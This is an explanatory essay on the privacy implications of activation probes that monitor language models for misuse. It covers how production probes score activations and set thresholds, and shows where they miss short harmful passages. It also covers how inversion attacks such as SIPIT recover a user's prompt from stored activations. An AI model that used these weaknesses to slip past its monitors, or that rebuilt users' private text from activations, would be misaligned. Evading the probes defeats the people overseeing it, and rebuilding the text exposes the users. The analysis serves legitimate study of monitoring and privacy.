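# Privacy and the Monitoring of AI Models' Internal Activations

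## What activations are and what a monitor leaves behind

Activations are the numbers that an AI language model computes internally while it processes text. Activation monitoring means reading them to detect misuse of the model or misbehaviour by it. Because activations are computed from what the user typed, a company that scores or stores them is handling data derived from the user's words, even if nobody there reads the conversation. Google already runs such monitors on its Gemini models, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

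Suppose someone writes "My chest hurts at night" to a chatbot and asks whether to see a doctor. While the model computes its reply, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's activations) estimates the probability that a bad answer could do serious harm. The probe outputs 0.93, which is above the company's threshold of 0.8, so the company's software records the time, the conversation's identifier, the category "high-stakes" and the score in a log. The user sees only the answer, not the log entry.

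The figures are invented, but such a probe exists. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained one on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and they give medical advice from a chatbot as an example of what it should detect. Two of their six evaluation sets consist of medical text. Across the test sets, the probe reached a mean AUROC above 0.91, where 1.0 means that every high-stakes case scores above every low-stakes one and 0.5 is chance. However, single words could cause false positives. The probe classified a question about leaving by the emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency". They warn that using the same method to detect users' vulnerabilities could make manipulation or surveillance easier.

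Providers already sort conversations by the user's apparent state. OpenAI (2025) describes a router that sends conversations showing signs of acute distress to particular models. Such a router need not read activations, but it must estimate how the user is feeling.

### From a sentence to activations

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "My chest hurts at night" is about five tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each vector. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers.

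Each layer has two main parts. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately. Each block adds its result to the existing vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), a paper on software for running probes, calls it the standard place to attach them.

At the lowest layer, the vector for the token "hurts" represents little more than the word itself. A few layers up, attention has added information from "My" and "chest", so the vector differs from the one "hurts" would have in "The defeat hurts". The vector for "night", at the end of the sentence, can contain traces of the whole sentence and of anything earlier in the conversation, which is one reason many probes read the last token of the prompt.

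An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. In GPT-2, which has 12 layers, a 23-character sentence of five tokens produces 60 activations, or 46,080 numbers. No person can read these numbers by eye, but they are not encrypted, and researchers have had some success at inversion, the reconstruction of text from activations.

The attention block also computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value. The model compares later tokens with the keys to find which earlier tokens matter, then uses the matching values. Keys and values do not change as the conversation grows, so the serving software saves them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. OpenAI's guide to prompt caching explains that the cache stores these vectors, not the tokens themselves. A later request that begins with the same text can reuse the cached vectors.

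This cache, which holds internal state computed from a user's words, can stay on a provider's hardware after the model has answered, even where no monitor runs. According to OpenAI's documentation on data controls, encrypted key-value data can remain on the machine that ran the model for up to 24 hours. Microsoft sets the same limit for extended caching on Azure. Some newer models limit their memory use by keeping a recurrent state instead, which they update as they process text. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) found that this state carries confidential prompt content into later computation, and that partial, noisy observations of it were enough to recover private facts.

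### How a probe produces a score

The simplest probe is linear, and its formula is short:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The constant b shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then converts the total into a score p between 0 and 1. With a toy activation of three numbers, h = (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), weights w = (0.8, 0.1, 1.1) and b = −1, the total is 1.48 and the score is about 0.81. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same formula for Anthropic's probes, where p estimates the probability that an exchange contains harmful content.

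Developers find w and b by collecting activations from labelled examples and adjusting the weights until the scores fit the labels. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that just 100 examples per class were enough to separate harmful from harmless prompts in 12 models. But the same paper found that two ways of extracting activations from one layer gave weights pointing in nearly perpendicular directions, and that removing the first direction left the second essentially intact. A high score therefore means that the activations resemble those from the labelled examples, and should not be treated as a direct measurement of intent. In the work by McKenzie and colleagues, the labels came from another model, GPT-4o, so "high-stakes" means roughly what GPT-4o would call high-stakes.

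A conversation has many tokens, so the operator has to combine their scores. The basic version that Kramár and colleagues describe averages w·h over every token at one middle layer; other versions take the highest value. Cunningham and colleagues average over a sliding window during training, so that one odd token cannot cause a whole exchange to be flagged. The combined score alone doesn't show which words produced it, but per-token scores do, so the operator's choice of which to keep afterwards affects privacy. In one example that McKenzie and colleagues plot, the per-token scores peak at "money" and "launder".

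The last step is to compare the score with a threshold, which Khatri set at 0.5 in a demonstration on GPT-2. A friendly remark about a recipe scored 0.025 and the model continued, while an insult scored 0.991 and the software stopped the request.

A probe detects only the property its developers chose in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder can find many features in a single activation that nobody specified beforehand. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how sparse autoencoders split an activation into a weighted combination of vectors from a learned dictionary, whose entries people label later by inspection.

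### Five kinds of record

Monitoring can leave behind anything from the raw vectors to a flag attached to a named customer. The table shows the five possibilities for the chest-pain question.

| Record | What it would contain | Who would normally hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation log | The vectors themselves, for some or all tokens and layers | Whoever runs the model: the provider, or a business hosting an open-weight model |
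| Feature or text summary | A list of active features, or a sentence such as "user describes chest pain at night" | The provider's research or safety staff |
| Score | 0.93, or one number for each token | The provider, in its monitoring logs |
| Flag | "High-stakes", with a time and perhaps a severity | The provider, and sometimes the business customer |
| Flag tied to an account | The flag plus the account or organisation behind it | The provider for its own accounts; the business customer for its staff and clients |

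The activation log holds the most information of these and takes up by far the most storage. Khatri's software handles activations as 32-bit numbers, so one GPT-2 vector takes up 3,072 bytes, while the word "night" takes up five. An operator with heavy traffic has good reason not to keep activations, and the software's logs record only the shape and number format of each array. Developers also collect activations before deployment, when they train a probe. The harmless examples that Kramár and colleagues used included real user traffic with personal details redacted.

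A summary is much smaller and anyone can read it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced a method in which one copy of a model describes an activation in English and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the activation closely, but it begins with activations paired with summaries of the text that came before them, so the method starts from summaries of what someone wrote. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a different method, which trains a model to answer plain-language questions about activations.

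Such a summary may describe the writer as well as the topic. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by native speakers of nine different languages to test whether the summaries reveal the writer's native language. The paper uses native language because it could help a model predict the next word, although a chatbot has probably not learned to mention it.

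Anthropic has already applied the method to real conversations from users who had agreed to let the company train on their data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that the explanations sometimes invent details, and that producing hundreds of tokens for every activation makes it impractical to cover a long transcript in full. Invented details can be a problem for privacy because a stored summary might attribute a heart condition to someone who only mentioned a sore chest.

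A score can be sensitive when it is stored with the name of the probe that produced it. The number 0.93 means nothing on its own, but with the probe's name it is an estimate about a particular conversation, in this case about somebody's health. OpenAI's documentation says its abuse-monitoring logs, which it keeps for up to 30 days by default, may contain classifier outputs. This description covers classifiers in general, whether or not they read activations.

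A flag records that a score passed the threshold, and many flags will be wrong. The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues built caught 43% of high-stakes cases when its threshold was set to flag 1% of low-stakes ones (a false positive rate of 1%). At those rates, if a thousand of a million conversations were high-stakes, the probe would flag 430 of the thousand and 9,990 of the rest. Over-flagging also happens outside experiments. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives.

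McKenzie and colleagues regard errors at this stage as tolerable when a flag only triggers a closer look, reasoning that such errors waste only computation. But for the user, a closer look also means that a second model or a human reviewer goes through a harmless conversation.

Tying flags to an account creates a history of them. Providers have a reason to want this. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, such as when someone repeatedly tests the safeguards. Such a history would also show that an account had asked about chest pain four times in a month.

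### The parties

The user who types the words normally holds none of the five records. A business customer often stands between the user and the model provider, such as a clinic that builds a symptom checker on the provider's model. The provider sees the clinic's account, while the clinic knows which patient was typing. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines is both the provider and the business customer.

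Providers differ over how much of this material they should receive. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) contrasts Anthropic, which requires business customers to accept logging, with OpenAI, which is testing a system meant to avoid it. In OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, automated systems examine related interactions, and the customer receives the full alert while OpenAI's staff receive only its category and severity.

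That arrangement protects the customer's secrets from the provider, but it does less for a user whose employer is the customer. If an employee asks a workplace assistant the chest-pain question and a monitor flags it, the full alert goes to the employer. The employee might well have preferred that a stranger at OpenAI see it, because the employer decides on promotions and sick leave.

An outside auditor who checks whether a monitor is accurate or whether a provider keeps its promises will almost certainly need access to some of the records. The state can also demand data or require companies to keep it. For example, OpenAI retains images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, even for customers with a zero-retention agreement, because US law requires it to report such material.

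This raises three questions for everyone on this list. Can a provider monitor its model without also monitoring the people who use it? Who may keep and open each kind of record, and for how long? And what does the law require, given that much of it applies only if a vector or a score counts as personal data?

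## How activation monitors run on live traffic

An activation monitor runs while the model processes a request and writes its reply. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the Iris Cyber Probe, a monitor that Reflection AI built to detect hacking-related misuse of its language model Beam.

In one of their examples, a simulated user directs an AI agent with access to a company's servers. The user first asks the agent to check what it can reach on a billing system, then in a second message tells it to overwrite the ledger with random bytes so that nobody can recover the original. The probe raises no alert on the first message. It raises one on the second, and another on the agent's reasoning and the command the agent writes to carry out the request.

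### Capturing activations

For every token, whether from the user or the model, Iris reads the 5,120 numbers that enter layer 26 of Beam (counting layers from zero). The billing conversation is 9,473 tokens long, so the probe processes about 48.5 million numbers.

Other developers capture more or less than this. Kramár and colleagues monitored only the text going into Gemini 2.5 Flash, not its replies. Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one vector. Their probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks in their test data when it used all layers, and a larger share when it used fewer. Developers therefore have a security reason to capture more of a model's internal state.

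Capturing activations is harder on a busy server than in a laboratory, because the serving software combines tokens from many people's requests into one array and processes them together. The monitor has to track which rows of the array belong to which request, and this changes at every step. A mistake could attach one user's score to another user's conversation. Undercurrent, the open-source software that Khatri describes, recalculates the assignment at each step and stops with an error if it finds a request it does not recognise. It also creates a separate copy of the probe for each request, so that data stored from one user's request does not affect another user's score.

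### Scoring the tokens

The linear probe described earlier scores each token from that token's activation alone. Iris also has a small memory, which it updates as the conversation goes on. For token t, the calculation has three steps:

z_t = f(h_t)

u_t = g(z_t, u_{t−1})

p_t = σ(w·u_t + b)

The function f compresses the activation h_t from 5,120 numbers to 64. The function g, a simple recurrent network, combines those 64 numbers with the memory from the previous token, u_{t−1}, to produce a new memory of 128 numbers. The last line is the formula for a linear probe, with the memory in place of the activation. The memory starts at zero in each new conversation.

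This helps with cases such as the billing ledger, since wiping a file can be routine maintenance or sabotage depending on what the user said earlier. The whole probe has 349,697 parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with roughly 501 billion in Beam. But the memory is more data derived from the user's messages, and the server has to hold it for as long as the probe follows the conversation.

The operator then has to turn thousands of token scores into one decision. Iris uses the highest score in each passage, without averaging. Cunningham and colleagues use an exponential moving average when their probe runs, which needs only one stored number:

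e_t = α·s_t + (1 − α)·e_{t−1}

Here s_t is the token's score before the sigmoid, e_t is the running average, and α sets how quickly old scores fade. With α = 0.5, token scores of 0, 4 and 0 give averages of 0, 2 and 1. With a threshold of 3, the single high score would not trigger a flag, but two scores of 4 in a row would bring the average to 3.

Averaging over a whole conversation fails when the harmful part is short. Kramár and colleagues hid harmful requests in very long prompts full of code, and a linear probe that averaged over every token missed 99% of them. Their preferred probe, which calculates a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest, missed 3%. With this method, ten tokens can determine whether a prompt containing an entire codebase gets flagged.

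### Separate thresholds for the user and the model

Reflection AI trained Iris, a probe, to detect both harmful requests from users and harmful help from the model. Each has its own threshold, and Iris flags a conversation if any passage scores above the threshold that applies to it. Iris can therefore flag a conversation for a user's harmful request even if Beam refuses it. Such a flag concerns the user's conduct, not the model's, which is relevant to whether misuse monitoring is also surveillance.

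A language model labelled the training data. It first divided each conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. It then worked through a fixed set of questions about Reflection AI's cyber policy to label each chunk harmful or harmless. If the label depended on a question with an uncertain answer, it left the chunk unlabelled. The training set had about a million labelled chunks.

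The researchers set the thresholds using a validation set, which is data held back from training, so that the probe flagged at most 5% of the harmless conversations in it. On a separate test set, Iris caught 93.1% of harmful chunks. Under the same limit, a text monitor based on Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, caught 72.7%.

The gap almost disappears when the monitors are compared on whole conversations. Iris flagged 94.1% of the harmful conversations and Kimi K3 flagged 92.6%. They flagged 5.44% and 5.85% of the harmless ones, respectively. Either monitor would therefore alert a provider to about the same number of users, and the probe's main advantage is in finding the harmful passages within a conversation. That could help privacy if reviewers opened only those passages.

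Even so, Iris flagged 10.8% of harmless chunks, while Kimi K3 flagged 7.2%. Most of Iris's errors were in conversations that also contained something harmful, where it flagged 21% of the harmless chunks, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless conversations. When the researchers inspected the flagged chunks from the partly harmful conversations by hand, many seemed to contain harmful content that the labelling model had missed.

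### Stopping the reply

A monitor can stop a harmful reply only if it scores the text before the user sees it. In Reflection AI's speed tests, the software held back each token until the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users and an extra graphics processor for the probe, the system produced 0.6% less text per second. When the probe shared a processor with the model, the loss was 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

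A probe can do most of its blocking before the model begins to answer. Alfano and colleagues replayed 1,282 attacks that had succeeded against Beam without the Iris probe. Iris flagged 1,171 before the answer began and another 24 while Beam was writing it. The attacker had received no feedback from Iris, so these figures do not show how well the probe would resist someone trying to evade it.

Undercurrent can run a probe inline or asynchronously. An inline probe can stop the request, but the model may have to wait for it. An asynchronous probe reads activations from a queue and causes no delay, though its score may arrive after the user has read the reply. By default, the probe has up to 30 seconds after a request ends to work through the queue, so activations can remain in memory briefly even if nobody saves them.

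A slow asynchronous probe can also miss much of the conversation. In one of Khatri's tests, a deliberately slowed probe processed 479 of 1,008 activations and the software discarded the rest. A low score from such a probe would be weak evidence that the conversation was harmless.

For inline probes, the operator decides what happens if the score does not arrive in time. Stopping the reply is safer against misuse, but the user then loses an answer for reasons unrelated to what they wrote. After five failures in a row, Undercurrent stops enforcing the time limit and sends a flag to the log. A provider that counted flags per account would have to exclude these flags because they record a software fault.

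### Passing cases to a monitor that reads text

Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. Alfano and colleagues estimate that Iris needs about 0.7 million arithmetic operations per token. Kimi K3 needs roughly 208 billion to read one token. An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, proposed having a probe check everything and sending only what it flags as suspicious to a classifier that needs more compute.

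Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, which guards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, works in this way. A linear probe checks every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If its score passes a threshold, the text goes to a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, which Anthropic trained as a classifier. The system then combines the two results:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

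Each z is a score before the sigmoid, so a negative value means "probably harmless". If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final value is −0.25, or a probability of about 0.44. The text classifier's score can thus outweigh the probe's if it is extreme enough.

Anthropic measured this system on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real conversations but does not act on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, and the final score would have led to a refusal for 0.05% of queries, so about 99% of the exchanges the classifier read would not have led to a refusal.

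This system gives most users more privacy than Anthropic's previous one, whose text classifiers checked all traffic. But Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, so a chemistry student's conversations are more likely to reach the second model than those of someone asking about recipes.

The design that Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini sets two thresholds for the probe's score. The system treats a prompt as harmless if its score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if its score is above the upper one. A language model reads the text only when the score falls between the two, which happened for about 8% of prompts at the best setting. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost.

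The two designs treat a wrongly suspected user differently. In Anthropic's design, the probe alone cannot cause a refusal, but every suspicious exchange gets a second check. The Gemini design skips that check when the probe's score is very high and relies on the score alone, so fewer suspicious prompts are examined again, but a user wrongly given a very high score gets no further review.

The published results also differ in whether they come from live traffic. Kramár and colleagues published error rates from test sets, although Google runs misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. Anthropic's rates come from real traffic. Alfano and colleagues measured the speed of Iris on a standard set of coding tasks and leave open how well the probe would transfer to other deployed systems.

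Some companies add further stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's internal traffic, with activation probes as "layer 0", followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

### How many flags are wrong

The rarer harmful conversations are, the larger the share of flags that are wrong. Suppose a provider handles 10 million harmless conversations and 100 harmful ones a day, and its monitor has a false positive rate of 0.1% and catches 93% of the harmful conversations. The monitor flags 10,000 harmless conversations and 93 harmful ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

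These assumed rates are optimistic, because a monitor that catches more harmful conversations usually flags more harmless ones too. Alfano and colleagues also ran Iris on 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users. At the threshold that gives the 93.1% result, Iris flagged 0.56% of these sessions and caught 94.1% of the harmful conversations in the main test set. At a stricter threshold, it flagged 0.09% of the sessions and caught 80.2% of the harmful conversations. The table applies both pairs of rates to the same imagined traffic.

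| Monitor | Harmless conversations flagged per day | Harmful conversations flagged per day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed rates (0.1% and 93%) | 10,000 | 93 | 0.9% |
| Iris, stricter threshold | about 9,000 | 80 | 0.9% |
| Iris, looser threshold | about 56,000 | 94 | 0.2% |

A second stage improves these odds considerably. Suppose a text classifier reads all the flagged conversations in the first row, clears 99% of the harmless ones and confirms 90% of the harmful ones. That leaves 100 false flags and 84 correct ones. The improvement depends on the two stages making different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less closely with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

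False flags also accumulate over time. If a monitor falsely flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, someone who has 20 a day would collect about seven false flags in a year. Long conversations are more likely to be falsely flagged than short ones because each additional token is another chance for a false alert.

The errors also fall unevenly across users. The probe that Kramár and colleagues preferred flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, such as how a well-known data breach happened. The difference was partly deliberate, because they gave errors on ordinary traffic 25 times the weight of errors on harmless security questions when they chose the threshold. That choice is understandable, since blocking ordinary users would make the product much worse. But a security analyst who asked 20 such questions a day would exceed the threshold more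 than once a day on average. An account's flags may therefore reveal more about its owner's job than about their intentions.

### What the operator stores

Logging settings largely determine how long the software keeps a score. Undercurrent writes the probe's results to a file or sends them to another system over the web, and its logs leave out the activations themselves. When it sends results over the web, it removes the text of the prompt by default, and operators can add filters that remove other fields.

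Khatri also recommends that operators disclose what they monitor and keep the data only as long as they need it, and the project's documentation discourages covert surveillance and the inference of sensitive personal traits. Operators do not have to follow this advice. The library's training example uses a probe that collects activations, and an operator could write a similar one for live traffic.

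Other monitors produce records that are much easier to read than a score. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a method in which Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. The software adds a short instruction to the conversation, and Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether it refused. Claude also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. The method takes little extra compute because the conversation is already in the key-value cache.

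With a false positive rate of 1%, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger text classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. An explanation is more useful to a reviewer than a number alone because it gives a reason the reviewer can check. It also means that a readable sentence about a user's conversation may exist even when the assessment is wrong. Each provider's retention and access rules determine how long it keeps these records and who may open them.

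Monitoring also gives providers a reason to keep the conversations themselves. Of the 52,387 conversations that Reflection AI used to train Iris, 27,994 were "deployment data", which normally means data from real use of a system. Alfano and colleagues do not say whose conversations these were, whether the users had agreed, or whether anyone had removed personal details, as Google did for its Gemini datasets.

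Training on deployment data and conversations from vendors improved Iris's performance on conversations from those sources. The researchers trained one version only on conversations from their own automated attacks and another on a similar-sized mixture that included deployment and vendor data. On test conversations from deployment and vendors, the first version scored 0.698 and the second 0.836, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score covers only false positive rates up to 10%, the range that matters most for a monitor.

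Text is more useful to a provider than stored activations for training probes. Reflection AI obtained its training activations by running recorded conversations, some of them produced by other models, through Beam. A provider that releases a new model can run the old text through that model in the same way, but activations from the previous model would be of little use for training the new probe.

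To see how much space a complete activation log would need, assume a model with 80 layers, 8,192 numbers in each vector and two bytes per number:

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes

That is about 1.3 megabytes per token, while the text of a token takes perhaps four bytes. If the 10 million daily conversations in the earlier example averaged 1,000 tokens each, their activations would fill about 13 petabytes a day, and their text about 40 gigabytes.

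Storing only some activations costs far less. One layer's activations for every token of the 10,000 wrongly flagged conversations would take about 164 gigabytes a day, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A single vector from the end of each of the 10 million conversations would take about the same space. Cost therefore discourages a provider from keeping everything, but it does little to protect the users whom the monitor has flagged or to stop the provider from keeping one vector from every other conversation.

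## Recovering a user's words from stored activations

If a provider stores the activations from a flagged conversation, someone who has them and the model that produced them can often work out what the user typed, sometimes word for word. Deleting the text but keeping the activations may therefore do little to protect the user's privacy.

This may seem surprising, because a model's layers repeatedly blend and rescale numbers, and such operations can lose information. Squaring, for example, turns both 3 and −3 into 9, so nobody can tell from the 9 which number went in. If a model treated text the same way, "My chest hurts at night" could produce the same activation as an unrelated sentence, and nobody could tell from the activation which one the user wrote.

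### Why different prompts produce different activations

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens in the type of model behind most chatbots. Mathematicians call a function injective if it never gives two different inputs the same output. In symbols, the theorem is:

s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

Here s and s′ are two prompts, θ stands for all the model's weights, and r is the final activation for a prompt's last token. If the prompts differ at all, so do the activations.

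The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right, and it has four main assumptions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- The weights start at random values from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.
- Every operation in the model is real-analytic, which roughly means that it is very smooth, with no jumps or corners.

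Nikolaou and colleagues checked the nonlinear functions in the feed-forward blocks of 18 well-known models, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that the last assumption held for all 18.

The proof starts with two different prompts and the squared distance between their activations:

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide, meaning that they share an activation, only where D is zero. Because the model is real-analytic, D is too, and a real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of points with zero volume. For example, if a model with a single weight θ turns one prompt into θ² and another into θ + 2, the two results are equal only when θ is 2 or −1. A weight drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being exactly either number.

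The next step is to show that D is not zero everywhere. One set of weights that separates the prompts is enough, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by making the last token attend almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ.

If a model starts with random weights, the probability that training creates a collision is zero, however many steps it takes. A gradient descent step can stretch or bend the space of possible weights, but it cannot squash a region with volume onto the zero-volume set where collisions occur. Since the number of possible prompts is finite, this holds for all pairs of prompts at once. Someone could still deliberately build a model with collisions, for instance by giving two words the same input vector.

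The theorem guarantees that two activations differ, but not that they differ by enough for a computer to distinguish them. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore searched for collisions in real models. They took 100,000 prompts from sources such as Wikipedia and public code and compared the activations for every pair, about 5 billion pairs in all. No pair came within their threshold of 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair at the first layer was 0.001 apart, a thousand times the threshold.

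The researchers then took the ten prompts with the most similar activations and added every token in the vocabulary to each of them. This gave more than 343 billion pairs for a single model, and again there were no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the most similar prompts they found were pieces of code that differed only in blank lines at the end.

### Limited precision

The theorem does not cover the rounding that real computers do. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to every layer but warns that the guarantee can fail if training clips values or uses low-precision arithmetic. Both are common when training large models.

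Some collisions must exist because the model accepts more possible prompts than a last-token activation has possible values. One activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so a single activation has room to distinguish all prompts of up to roughly 3,900 tokens, but the model accepts prompts of about 128,000 tokens. Most of the long prompts that collide would be meaningless strings of tokens, however, and real text is much more predictable.

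Collisions between real texts appear to be rare. Von Strauss tested a pool of 100,000 texts on models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families and found no collisions at the models' normal precision or after rounding the stored activations to 8 bits per number. Rounding to 4 bits produced a few, mostly in the deepest layers. A collision would prevent an attacker from telling which of two particular prompts the user wrote, but if both were about chest pain, the attacker would still learn the topic.

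### Rebuilding a prompt token by token

Even if every prompt produces a unique activation, an attacker still has to work out which prompt produced a given one. Trying every possible prompt is hopeless, because GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of 20 tokens.

Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, recovers one token at a time. This works because, in a left-to-right model, the activation for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it.

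Suppose a model's vocabulary has only the words "my", "chest" and "hurts", and each activation has two numbers. An attacker has the three activations from a three-word message. The attacker runs the model on each possible first word, finds the one whose activation matches the first stored activation, and then moves on to the second word.

| Position | Stored activation | What the model computes for each candidate | Recovered word |
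|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 0.9) | "my" (0.2, 0.9); "chest" (1.1, −0.3); "hurts" (−0.6, 0.4) | my |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.1) | "my my" (0.4, 1.2); "my chest" (0.7, 0.1); "my hurts" (−0.3, 0.8) | chest |
| 3 | (−0.1, 1.5) | "my chest my" (0.9, 0.6); "my chest chest" (1.3, −0.2); "my chest hurts" (−0.1, 1.5) | hurts |

This takes at most nine attempts, whereas trying every possible three-word message could take 27. The difference grows quickly with message length. Recovering a 20-token prompt from GPT-2 takes at most about a million attempts.

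SIPIT usually needs to try far fewer tokens, because it uses gradients to choose which one to try next. A gradient shows how to change a guess so that its activation moves closer to the stored one. Nikolaou and colleagues tested SIPIT on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each; 90% were meaningful sentences and the rest were random tokens. It recovered every prompt exactly, taking an average of 28 seconds on one graphics processor. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour per prompt. HardPrompts, an older gradient-based method, recovered none of the prompts.

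SIPIT also recovered all 150 of the 100-token prompts tested on GPT-2, in about two minutes each. On larger models, it was tested only on short prompts. It recovered all 50 prompts of 10 tokens on versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights compressed to 4 bits. The average time was 112 seconds for Mistral and 549 seconds for Llama, whose vocabulary is four times as large.

At Llama's rate of about 55 seconds per token, recovering a 1,000-token conversation would take roughly 15 hours on one processor, assuming the time per token stayed the same. That would be too slow for reading everyone's conversations but practical for investigating one person.

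### What the attacker needs

SIPIT needs the model's weights, so a log stolen from a company that keeps its weights secret is much harder for an outsider to use. Secret weights do not protect users from the company itself, or from an employee with access to both the log and the model. If the log comes from an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights.

The attacker also needs one layer's activations at every token position, starting from the first. Reflection AI's Iris probe already reads these activations, so an operator that saved the probe's input would have the ones SIPIT requires. Nikolaou and colleagues also name a leaked key-value cache as a possible source, and this cache can be kept after the reply is finished.

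Recovering a prompt would be much harder from a log that contained only the last token's activation. The theorem implies that it is possible in principle, since that activation almost always belongs to only one prompt. But SIPIT needs the earlier activations to confirm the first words, so it cannot recover the prompt from such a log. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this case to future work.

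SIPIT can still find the right token when the stored numbers contain errors, as long as the error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. Nikolaou and colleagues describe activations as "the prompt in disguise" and argue that companies storing them should have the same data-protection duties as companies storing the text.

### An auditor who keeps copies

Two months before that paper appeared, *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) had shown that attackers could recover approximate versions of much longer prompts. The attackers it considers include an outside auditor who is permitted to inspect a model's activations for safety reasons and secretly keeps copies, and a company that runs some of a model's layers for someone else.

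An attacker who has the model's weights can start with blank input vectors and adjust them until the model produces activations close to the stored ones. The attacker then replaces each input vector with the most similar real token. Unlike SIPIT, this method works on all positions at once.

The attack was tested on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B with the longest prompts from two medical datasets and two coding datasets. The longest prompt, at 4,112 tokens, was a person's account of a herpes diagnosis and its effect on a relationship. The attack recovered it with a token F1 of 86.88%. F1 combines the share of the original tokens that the attack found with the share of its output that was correct.

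The attack recovered none of the long prompts perfectly. In one, it changed "friend" to "boyfriend" and inserted stray symbols and words from other languages. Such errors could mislead a reader about a detail, but the reader would still learn most of what the user wrote.

The attack still worked on the larger Llama-3.3-70B, where it reached an F1 of 88% on prompts about mental health. But it took seven times as long as on the smaller model and needed ten times as much memory.

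### Recovery without the weights

An auditor might see activations without having the weights. In that case, Dong and colleagues assume the auditor can send their own texts to the model and record the resulting activations. The auditor then uses these pairs of texts and activations to train a second model to translate activations back into text.

Trained on about 9,500 general examples, this attack reached an F1 of 89% when recovering mental-health prompts from the activations of Llama-3-8B's middle layer. It did much worse on coding prompts because it had seen little similar text in training. An attacker without the weights therefore needs a reasonable idea of what users write about. Someone auditing a medical chatbot could guess this easily, but it would be harder for someone auditing a general assistant.

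A business that fine-tunes a public model may also expect its private version to offer some protection. When Dong and colleagues attacked a medical version of Llama 3 using a copy they had built from the public model, they achieved an F1 of at most 43% on mental-health prompts. A trained decoder can do better. *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (Dai, Lu and Zhou, 2025) studies shared training projects in which several parties each run some of a model's layers and pass activations to one another. One party secretly tries to read the private text that the others are using to train the model.

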